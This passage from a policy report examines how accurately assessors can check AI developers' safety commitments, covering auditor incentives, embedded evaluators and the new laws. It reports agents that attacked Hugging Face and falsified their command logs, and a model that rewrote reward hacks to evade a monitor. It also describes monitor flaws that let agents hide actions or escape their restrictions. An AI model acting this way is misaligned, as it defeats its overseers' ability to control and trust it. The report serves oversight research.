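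The paradox also applies only to fines already large enough to deter. In the starting case, a fine below 250 would not deter developers even if the inspector checked them all, so raising the fine from 200 to 400 would cut violations from 100% to 10%.

The inspector can also solve this problem by committing to an inspection rate in advance. If a contract obliges it to inspect 63% of developers whatever it expects to find, no developer in the starting case gains by violating. With the doubled fine, 32% is enough, so a larger fine reduces the number of inspections needed for deterrence, as in the basic theory. An inspector that will face the same developers for years may achieve a similar result without a contract, because it has a reputation for vigilance to protect.

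The balance may also never settle. Agarwal and colleagues show that neither side has a stable strategy in their version of the game, and they point out that players who learn by trial and error can cycle between strategies. They therefore suggest changing the rewards over time, and they tested this on two language models. The first wrote code or declined to answer, and the second tried to write a test that would expose a fault in the code. A controller switched between eight sets of rewards. By the end, 28.6% of the first model's responses were faulty code, compared with about 60% under fixed rewards.

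That is a large improvement, but it comes from a single training run for each method. On a separate set of problems, the model also declined so often that it solved fewer than a model trained with simple fixed rewards. The experiment is weak evidence about human inspectors, who do not learn through small adjustments to a network's weights.

Success can make AI assessors less vigilant, and this lesson seems the most likely to survive these objections. This is an inference, but the same thing happened in the model of Alalawi and colleagues, where regulators rewarded for catching unsafe developers stopped enforcing once few such developers were left.

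### Paying auditors for catches

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) examines how a government should pay private auditors when it cannot tell good ones from bad. It adds auditors to a race model like the one in the previous section. A thorough auditor catches 60% of unsafe developers, while a cursory one catches none. Being thorough costs an auditor 1 unit more than it earns from clients. Developers see which kind of auditor they have before they decide how safe to be.

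The government can pay every auditor a flat amount, pay only for catching unsafe developers, or pay everyone and take the money back from an auditor that let an unsafe developer through. Bova et al. call the last two "Adversarial" and "Vigilant" incentives. The table below shows what auditors earn per developer when the payment is 1.2, with the thorough auditor's earnings first in each cell.

| How developers behave | Flat payment | Payment for catches | Payment withdrawn after a miss |
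|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only under a thorough auditor | 0.2 or 1.2 | −1 or 0 | 0.2 or 0 |
| Always unsafe | 0.2 or 1.2 | −0.28 or 0 | −0.57 or 0 |
| Always safe | 0.2 or 1.2 | −1 or 0 | 0.2 or 1.2 |

A flat payment always leaves cursory auditors better off than thorough ones. Paying auditors for each unsafe developer they catch fails where auditing matters most, although it looks more efficient because the government pays only for results. Developers that adapt to their auditor behave safely under a thorough one, which then has nothing to catch and loses 1. A cursory auditor that caught 20% of unsafe developers would earn 0.24 from developers that a thorough one would have deterred. In the simulations, no auditor invests in thoroughness, and developers act as if there were no auditors, even when the government spends more on catches.

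Withdrawing the payment after a miss makes it worthwhile to be thorough in the first row, because the auditor earns money when no violation happens. Many auditors then become thorough and many developers become safe, mainly in the middle zone of the race model, where developers would do better if they all played safe. But once developers are safe regardless of their auditor, a cursory auditor earns 1 more than a thorough one, so auditors grow complacent and some unsafe behaviour returns.

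Higher payments keep more auditors thorough. Bova et al. worry that higher payments also lead to over-regulation, although this matters less when a disaster would mostly harm people outside the industry. The benefits of paying auditors also shrink when there are only about ten companies instead of fifty, which is a more awkward finding for frontier AI because it has only a dozen or so developers.

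The scheme also relies on the government learning about violations that the auditor missed. If it learns of only some of them, a thorough auditor does better than a cursory one only when the payment multiplied by the share discovered exceeds 1. With a payment of 1.2, the government would have to discover more than 83% of the missed violations, and if it could find that many violations itself, it would hardly need auditors. Raising the payment to 3 lowers the required share to just over a third.

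### Whether pay for catches invites wrongful findings

Auditors in this model never accuse a safe developer. But in an earlier version of the paper, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) warn that auditors paid for catching violations might fake or exaggerate findings, especially when developers are trying to be safe and there is little real misconduct to report. They add that a reputation system can have the same effect if it gives the best ratings to auditors that report the most violations.

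The risk of false findings depends on what an auditor loses by making one. An auditor paid a bonus for every finding, true or not, would earn the most by reporting every developer, and deterrence would disappear. The enforcer could deduct money for findings that prove wrong, but the right deduction is hard to set.

In the earlier example with suspicion scores, the halfway threshold deters best. If 10% of developers violate, a developer with a score exactly at that threshold has a 10% chance of being a violator. An auditor will choose this threshold if it earns 9 for each correct finding and loses 1 for each wrongful one. If the two amounts were equal, it would report only developers that are more likely guilty than not, and would catch 46% of violators. If violations fell to 1%, the ratio would have to rise to 99 to 1 to keep the auditor at the same threshold. A fixed bonus scheme that works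 at first therefore makes the auditor too cautious as violations become rarer.

Some AI assessors may face a mild version of these incentives even without a formal bonus, though this is an inference. A watchdog that attracts donations and press coverage when it finds a scandal has a reason to read ambiguous evidence as a violation, while an evaluator that needs the developer's permission to return has a reason to read it as compliance.

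### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

An auditor that depends on its client may understand evidence of a violation and still leave it out of the report. Suppose the auditor would lose a contract worth 10 a year if it reported the violation. If it stays silent and the violation later comes to light, it suffers reputational damage worth 50. With a 10% chance of discovery, its expected loss from staying silent is 5, which is less than the 10 it would lose by reporting.

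If an auditor with an 80% catch rate and a 10% false-alarm rate drops half its findings, correct and mistaken alike, those rates fall to 40% and 5%. The difference between them halves, so the penalty needed for deterrence doubles.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a remedy on industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants had to have their pollution audited, and each chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were usually higher.

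The researchers changed the arrangement for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other staff repeated the measurements at some of the plants, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on how well their readings matched the repeat measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that were over the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution.

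This is much better evidence than the models provide, because the trial involved real auditors with real clients and its effect extended to smokestack emissions. The result matches the arithmetic above, in which random assignment and central payment mean auditors no longer lose out by being honest, and back-checks make it riskier for them to stay silent. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so we cannot tell clearly from the trial how much each contributed.

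The idea that the same reforms would work for AI companies is an inference. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions again a few weeks later and compare the two readings. It would be harder to repeat an interview with an engineer, or to reconstruct what a model could do before its developer retrained it. Random assignment also requires several interchangeable auditors, but few organisations can evaluate a frontier model.

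### Who pays and admits AI assessors

AI companies mostly decide who assesses them and on what terms, including payment. METR did not accept payment when OpenAI asked it to help investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to CNBC (2026). The nonprofit relies on contributions, which came to $13.6 million in 2024. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the companies it evaluates employ thousands.

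For some of its assessments, Anthropic has chosen the more conventional arrangement of paying the assessor, Accenture. Staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will work inside Anthropic to test its safeguards. Anthropic cites urgency as its reason and says that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". CNBC also quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who asks whether an auditor would lose business after an unfavourable report.

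An assessor that takes no money from a developer still depends on the developer's goodwill for access. METR can pay its own staff, but it needs OpenAI's permission to examine OpenAI's internal records. A developer that dislikes a report can offer less access next time, and the assessor knows this while writing. The threat is weaker for an assessor with secure funding, which can withdraw and publicly explain why.

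On 16 November 2026, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first "embedded" assessors, which work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest, observing cool-off periods and resolving disputes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will help analyse models during training, and that its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. An assessor that helps build the product may become reluctant to criticise it, much as an accountant might after advising on the accounts.

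In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers think the new programme falls well short of that. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, no standards for such work exist yet, and it expects to deepen the relationships.

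Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge but calls the partners credible and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. The weakness of this arrangement is that nobody can prevent OpenAI from ending their access.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The rules on talking to employees matter more because of a dispute that began weeks earlier. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, during their investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

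Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, and that she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

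OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Its public statement denies that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). METR declined to comment.

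Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has not published evidence for its version, although employers often have legal reasons not to. The researchers feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to withdraw from METR, but METR was among the assessors it admitted in November. This counts against the most alarming interpretation but doesn't settle why OpenAI dismissed the researchers.

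Either way, the dismissals could make assessments less accurate if other employees become afraid to talk, even if no one threatens the assessor. Suppose an assessor finds 60% of a company's shortfalls by reading its documents and learns of half the rest from its staff, for a catch rate of 80%. If fear halves the number of tips, the catch rate falls to 70%. With a false-alarm rate of 10% and a gain of 100 from falling short, the penalty needed for deterrence rises from 143 to 167.

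A developer has secrets to protect and will admit fewer outsiders if it cannot trust its staff to respect the rules, which is a reason to make the rules clear. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside organisations "so that no one has to guess". OpenAI says it strongly agrees with their recommendations. Mowshowitz observes that it would have said so whether or not it meant it, and considers clear rules an early test of whether it did.

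### Licensed verifiers and their critics

One proposal would replace these private arrangements with a licensed profession. The government would set safety standards, and competing "independent verification organisations" would check whether AI systems meet them. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes the idea, describes a version in which developers opt in to earn a trusted signal and more legal certainty. California has adopted a form of the proposal, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers.

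*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece from Fathom in the Washington Examiner, compares the work of such verifiers to a crash test of the product rather than an audit of whether a company kept its word. In the terms used earlier, this is closer to an adequacy review than a compliance review, so these verifiers would not necessarily check a company's promises.

Supporters of private verification argue that private experts understand the technology better than officials and that competition would keep their methods up to date. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, as plants did in Gujarat before the trial.

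Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares AI auditors to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate bundles of loans, and took their business elsewhere if an agency would not award the top rating. The government had certified the agencies, but any penalty for inaccurate ratings was years away and too small to threaten them, while withholding the top rating would have lost them customers immediately. Scholl also doubts that an AI company's customers would insist on strict auditors, because much of the harm from a failure would fall on other people.

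Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, accepts that verifiers could become dependent on the large AI companies and "start rubber-stamping stuff". He told CNBC that government oversight is the key to preventing this. Under the proposal, as Scholl describes it, verifiers can lose their licence if they fail to ensure that the government's standards are met. Whether this threat works depends on how often anyone discovers a failure. If a licence is worth 100 to a verifier and a client is worth 10, concealing a violation to keep the client loses the verifier money on average only if the chance of discovery is above 10%.

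Scholl also considers random assignment, but argues that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve verifiers' methods. This seems too pessimistic, because although random assignment would end competition for clients, verifiers could still compete on accuracy if those that did best in back-checks received more assignments or higher fees. Gujarat's auditors were assigned at random and, in the second year, had an incentive to be accurate. Scholl's objection is stronger if nobody can check verifiers' work, because they could then compete only for clients.

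### Insurers and pooled funding

AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers have a financial reason to judge risk accurately, because one that overlooks a danger pays the resulting claims and one that exaggerates it loses customers to cheaper rivals. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) adds that insurance can correct weak incentives to take care. For example, a homeowner deciding whether to fireproof a house may ignore the benefit to neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street will take it into account.

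Insurers seem less eager to take on this role. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes new exclusions for AI and a lack of data on the frequency and size of losses. It proposes a national database of AI incidents and government cover for catastrophic losses that private insurers cannot absorb.

Limits on insurance cover are a serious problem for the risks that safety frameworks address. Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point, which reduces expected losses by $1 billion. An insurer whose liability is capped at $1 billion saves only $10 million in expected claims. Government cover may persuade insurers to enter the market, but it doesn't give them a reason to care about losses above their limit. An insurer also has little reason to report a developer's broken promise if it doesn't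 affect expected claims.

Pooled funding, which Anthropic favours in the long term, deals with payment more directly. Developers or taxpayers would pay into a common fund, and a body that no developer controls would choose the assessors. Assessors would then no longer fear losing a client, though they would still need developers to give them access. But pooled funding by itself would pay assessors a flat amount, and Bova et al. find that cursory auditors do best under flat payment.

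The fund would therefore need to check the assessors' work, and it could do so even when there are few real violations. Agarwal and colleagues cite a result by Rahman that occasional, deliberately created violations can keep a monitor honest. In an AI company, someone might remove a test record, with the enforcer's approval, to see whether the assessor notices.

In the inspection game, an inspector with a catch rate of 80% inspects only if at least 6.25% of developers commit violations. If the fund planted violations in slightly more than 6.25% of cases and charged the inspector the same 20 for missing one, inspecting would be worthwhile even if every developer kept its promises. Because the inspector would then always inspect, a larger fine would deter developers instead of reducing inspections.

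Planted violations would also show how often the assessor catches violations, and cases known to be clean would show how often it raises false alarms. But the assessor must not be able to tell a planted violation from a real one, and the developer would have to help plant it without revealing to the assessor that it was planted. With so few frontier developers, the fund would probably need years to collect enough cases for a reliable estimate.

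## How accurately AI developers can be assessed today

Nobody appears to have published a catch rate or a false-alarm rate for any organisation that assesses AI developers' commitments. Measuring these rates requires cases where the right answer is already known, such as planted violations, and apparently no AI company has tried that. The nearest measured rates are for software.

Developers use AI monitors to read records of their AI agents' actions and flag misbehaviour. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites METR's finding that monitors caught 52% of misbehaviour on average when they couldn't see the agents' written reasoning and 80% when they could. Suppose better access also raised human assessors' detection rate from 52% to 80%, and they wrongly reported 10% of compliant developers in both cases. The penalty needed for deterrence would then fall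 from 2.4*g* to 1.4*g*.

Detection rates also depend on whether anyone is trying to hide what they are doing. Anthropic found that its monitoring reliably detected about 90% of known reward hacks, in which a model earns a high training score without doing the task properly. It then had a model repeatedly rewrite detected hacks while reading the monitor's reasoning, and about 40% of them ended up below the monitor's severity threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard, but a developer that wanted to deceive an assessor could similarly learn from the assessor's earlier reports.

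Charnock and colleagues give no false-alarm rates alongside these figures, so they cover only half of what the deterrence condition needs.

### Scoring companies on what they publish

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangers, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to make AI-generated images and audio identifiable. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

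OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, but it had signed a year after the first group and so had less time to publish. The average was about 53%.

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 75.6% of them. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people who each gave points to half of the indicators at random would agree 50% of the time. If the two scorers made mistakes independently and equally often, each was wrong about 14% of the time. The whole team then discussed the disagreements, which probably corrected many of these mistakes. The discussion could not correct mistakes that both scorers made, for example because neither had found the relevant document.

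The finished study also gives two different average scores for protecting model weights, 17% and 22.9%. The whole gap comes from Palantir, which appears in a list of eleven companies with no points for this commitment but has all three points in the table of scores. A regulator that relied on the study could accuse Palantir or clear it, depending on whether it used the list or the table.

A score of zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. It does not mean that they found the company had broken it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company may have kept the others without publishing anything about them. It may have had a good reason not to publish how it protects its model weights, since a detailed description of its defences could help a thief.

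Suppose an assessor nevertheless treated every zero as a shortfall. Perhaps 95% of companies with poor security publish no convincing evidence of good security, but 60% of companies with good security don't either. Those figures would be the assessor's catch rate and false-alarm rate, so the penalty would have to exceed 2.9*g* to deter companies. If half of all companies had good security, a zero would raise the probability of a shortfall only from 50% to 61%. Companies could also escape the penalty by publishing a reassuring description of their security, whether or not it was true.

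Points can also be misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for making AI-generated content identifiable, many because they had no image or audio models for the promise to cover. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues chose to give credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the goal, because nobody had defined what "protecting children" required.

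### Rating the promises themselves

Safety frameworks differ between companies, unlike the commitments to the White House, which were the same for every company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, depending on how fully it addressed that criterion. A firm promise earned more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher scored three of the four areas, another scored the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency.

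Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. The ratings cover the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, before the rewrite that removed its commitment to pause.

These scores measure what companies promise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may underrate a company that does more than it writes down and overrate one that writes detailed promises and ignores them. They also checked whether a framework describes a process without judging the quality of that process, so a company could earn marks for promising an outside audit and then hire an incompetent auditor.

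xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its evaluations, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report these results. This did not affect xAI's rating of 16%, which depends only on the text of the framework.

xAI could dispute even this shortfall by saying that the promise was still a draft, since it did not publish the final framework until August. The draft also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded these limits in tests of its hacking ability, and the final version left them out.

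Ratings that measure different things can also rank companies differently. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta just above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework was more explicit. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Both ratings may be accurate, but a customer who used the first to judge how companies behave would be misled about Meta.

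The ratings are more useful to an assessor as a guide to how much there is to check, because it is hard to say that a developer has fallen short of a vague framework.

### Documents, processes and risk levels

Promises to publish a document are the easiest to check. Anyone can see whether a model card exists and when it appeared. Nobody has measured the error rates, but apart from disputes over what the promise covered, the catch rate must be close to 1 and the false-alarm rate close to 0. With rates of 98% and 1%, a penalty just above 1.03*g* would deter. But a published report only shows that the company wrote it, and checking the tests it describes falls under the second kind of commitment.

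Evidence of whether a company followed an internal process, such as running certain tests before release, is mostly inside the company, so outsiders must either trust its account or treat its silence as suspicious. An assessor with access to records and staff can do much better, but the records may be incomplete. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. The agents had also learned to falsify the record of their commands, which affected roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed. If a shortfall left only one trace, equally likely to be anywhere in the activity, an assessor who read every available transcript perfectly would still miss about one shortfall in ten.

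A company's statistics about its own processes can be true but misleading. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its internal agents' traffic, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which the agents attacked Hugging Face. An assessor who confirmed the percentage without checking what traffic was unmonitored would have missed the most important gap.

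Promises to keep a model below a certain level of risk are the hardest to check, because even an honest developer with complete records may not know whether it has kept them. Brundage and colleagues list several weaknesses in the standard tests of what a model can do. Some tests contain faulty questions, and models may have seen some questions during training, which makes the models look more capable than they are. A test may also measure something other than the danger it is supposed to represent. When experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour directly, the result depends on their skill, so finding none may only mean that they did not try the right thing. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

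Even assessors with unusually good access can be left with wide uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's own research, which matters because AI systems that improve their successors could become dangerous quickly. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's result as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

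Suppose a developer had promised to stay below twice the earlier rate, and the assessor reported a shortfall whenever its estimate exceeded that limit. The table assumes that METR's range is a 90% interval and that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| True rate if the developer complies | True rate if it falls short | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Penalty must exceed about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
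| 1.3 | 3 | 94% | 5% | 1.1*g* |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 81% | 13% | 1.5*g* |
| 1.8 | 2.2 | 65% | 34% | 3.3*g* |

The same assessor judges developers far from the limit accurately but those close to it poorly, so no single pair of error rates describes how well it checks promises of this kind.

The wording of the limit also makes it harder to tell whether a developer has crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself, said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. She had to interpret both the policy and an uncertain measurement to reach that view.

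### Four levels of assurance

How much an assessor can find depends heavily on what it sees. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and cost | What the auditor can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; systems the company does not disclose |
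| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Carelessness; favourable results selected from many; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas it did not examine; sustained concealment |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large training runs that the company does not disclose | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception by a well-funded company | Entirely new methods of evasion |

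At the first level, the auditor mostly takes the company's statements on trust, so this level is suitable for promises about documents and some tests of capabilities, but not for promises about internal processes. At the second level, the auditor repeats some of the company's evaluations, interviews staff and inspects the records of its decisions. The auditor can also compare statistical signatures to confirm that the model it tested is the one in public use. Such a comparison might have settled the dispute over which model Google's Deep Think ran on.

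A second-level auditor examines only a sample of a company's procedures, so it is more likely to catch a company that cuts corners repeatedly than one that does so once. Suppose it checks a random 30% of the procedures the company promised and always recognises a shortfall in the ones it checks. It would catch a single shortfall 30% of the time, but if the company cut corners in five procedures, it would find at least one of them about 83% of the time.

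Brundage and colleagues also warn that an auditor can correctly assess what it examined and still be wrong about the company as a whole. The public version of a model may have good safeguards while a version for one large customer, or for the company's own engineers, has fewer. A new tool or a small change to a filter can also make a finding obsolete within days or weeks, so an accurate audit in March is weak evidence that the company kept its promises in June.

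They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought the third might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if large investments began soon, though they were uncertain about both. The audits that developers can commission today therefore mostly detect honest mistakes and sloppiness. Auditors who assume that nobody is deceiving them will be least likely to catch the developers that most need deterring.

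### Fewer mistakes in a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues suggest several ways for the company to reduce mistaken results, including giving reviewers enough information and choosing reviewers that sell it no other services.

Reviewers also need the right expertise. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms high on experience with compliance reviews and low on knowledge of AI, and evaluation organisations such as METR the reverse. They therefore suggest pairing the two. Each would cover subjects that the other cannot judge.

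If a framework is vaguely worded, the company or the reviewer can turn it into a list of specific controls before the review begins and then check each one. A company that helps draw up the list may, however, settle doubtful points in its own favour. Companies can also write more of their promises in if-then form. Anthropic's policy, for example, used to say that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. A reviewer could never find a violation of that sentence, but could easily check a promise to consult experts whenever a test score passed a stated level.

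Even a well-informed reviewer with a precise list depends partly on employees, who may have reasons to stay silent besides fear of retaliation. They may doubt that speaking up would change anything, stand to gain financially from an early release, or worry that admitting a known problem would help someone sue the company for negligence. Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers and clear rules about what confidentiality agreements allow. These measures would mainly reduce missed violations, since employees have little reason to hide evidence that the company kept its promises.

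Wrongful findings need a different remedy. Brundage et al. and Charnock et al. both propose letting the developer correct factual errors before publication. The developer will probably dispute some correct findings too, so this helps only if the assessor keeps the final say.

### The case for assessors inside companies

Charnock and colleagues argue that embedded assessors, who have access like an employee's, can assess a company more deeply because they can question the people who built a system and follow up anything unexpected. They can also notice omissions by comparing what the company gives them with what they see around them. Developers may show more to someone using a company computer in a supervised room than they would send over the internet.

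The main evidence comes from a pilot in March 2026, in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic and much less likely to monitor that traffic. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The system also failed to monitor agents that other agents had started, and simple tricks reliably fooled the monitors. Someone testing only the finished model from outside could hardly have found any of these flaws.

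Apollo Research makes a similar point about the Hugging Face attack, which happened too early in development for tests of a finished model to catch it. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was then preparing to become an embedded assessor, but METR's pilot also supports the conclusion.

Embedded assessment also has costs. Charnock and colleagues discuss three:

- Assessors may learn trade secrets, sometimes just by overhearing a conversation. Supervision, company-owned devices and a waiting period before they can work for a competitor reduce this risk.
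- Assessors may find things that damage the company's reputation or that a court could later force them to disclose. While the arrangement is voluntary, companies that admit assessors take this risk and companies that refuse avoid it.
- The work takes up scarce staff on both sides. METR and Redwood planned two days at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation and needed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help.

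The last example also shows that access alone doesn't guarantee accuracy. The investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and they could not question the model involved in the attack. An assessor with more evidence than it can read may miss violations that the evidence shows.

Charnock and colleagues mention clauses meant to make companies more willing to be assessed, which would let a developer withdraw before the assessor publishes its findings. Such a clause would undo much of the benefit of assessment, because developers would withdraw mostly when the findings were bad. The published reports would then be more favorable than assessors' findings overall.

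### What embedded assessors have reported

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). METR's report on research acceleration followed three weeks later. Under the terms, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether the conclusions depended on it.

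METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic says it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. Outside experts therefore cannot check how METR weighed this evidence, which is the step where it was most likely to go wrong.

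A week after Anthropic's announcement, METR and Redwood published a summary of their review of OpenAI's monitoring system, which one researcher from each conducted between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape their restrictions and use all of a user's permissions. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws that affected its safeguards in actual use, but the assessors have not verified this.

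OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary. Unlike METR in its work with Anthropic, the two organisations could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. They expect more openness in future. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors always state whether a redaction affects their conclusions.

An assessor with better access to a company may still publish fewer shortfalls if it must keep some findings secret. Suppose an embedded assessor catches 80% of shortfalls but can publish only half of what it finds. It publicly reports 40% of shortfalls, fewer than an outsider who catches 50% and publishes everything. The company may still fix the problems it hears about privately, but an enforcer that relies on public reports would learn of fewer shortfalls. Confidential reports to the enforcer would avoid this.

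Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that developers still have considerable control over which risks outsiders investigate. Even an assessor that is accurate on the subjects it covers has a catch rate of zero on subjects it isn't allowed to examine.

So far, embedded assessors have mostly studied whether safeguards work and how dangerous models might be, which is closer to an adequacy review than to a compliance review. A flaw in a monitoring system breaks a promise only if the company promised monitoring without that flaw. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that embedded assessors try to verify or disprove each one and report publicly, which would bring the two kinds of review closer together.

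### From findings to error rates

The flaws that embedded assessors found were probably real. An assessor that gets an agent's actions past a monitor has demonstrated the flaw, and OpenAI corrected flaws instead of denying them. The false-alarm rate for such findings should therefore be low, though it would be higher for judgements such as whether a company tested its model adequately.

The number of flaws that assessors find is not enough to calculate their catch rate, because nobody knows how many they missed. Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking and releasing some, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Two assessors could use the same method by searching the same system separately. If the first found 12 flaws and the second found 10, with 6 on both lists, the first would have caught 6 of the second's 10. Its catch rate would be about 60%, and the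 system would contain about 20 flaws, including about 4 that neither assessor found.

This method needs no planted violations, but it assumes that assessors work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Real assessors tend to notice the same obvious flaws and miss the same obscure ones, which would make the estimated catch rate too high. If two assessors with equal access still found mostly different flaws, that would be strong evidence that each was missing many.

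## Who punishes shortfalls at frontier AI companies, and how reliably

Even an accurate assessor's findings create legal risk only if somebody can act on them. Three American states and the European Union now have laws that let an authority penalise frontier developers over safety. The laws differ in who looks for shortfalls and even more in the size of the fines. For the largest developers, the maximum fine in the European Union is more than a thousand times the maximum for a single violation in California.

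### Four laws compared

California's SB 53 came first and, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), inspired the laws in New York and Illinois. The main duties in all three laws fall on "large frontier developers", which SB 53 defines as companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

| | California (SB 53) | Illinois (SB 315) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
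|---|---|---|---|---|
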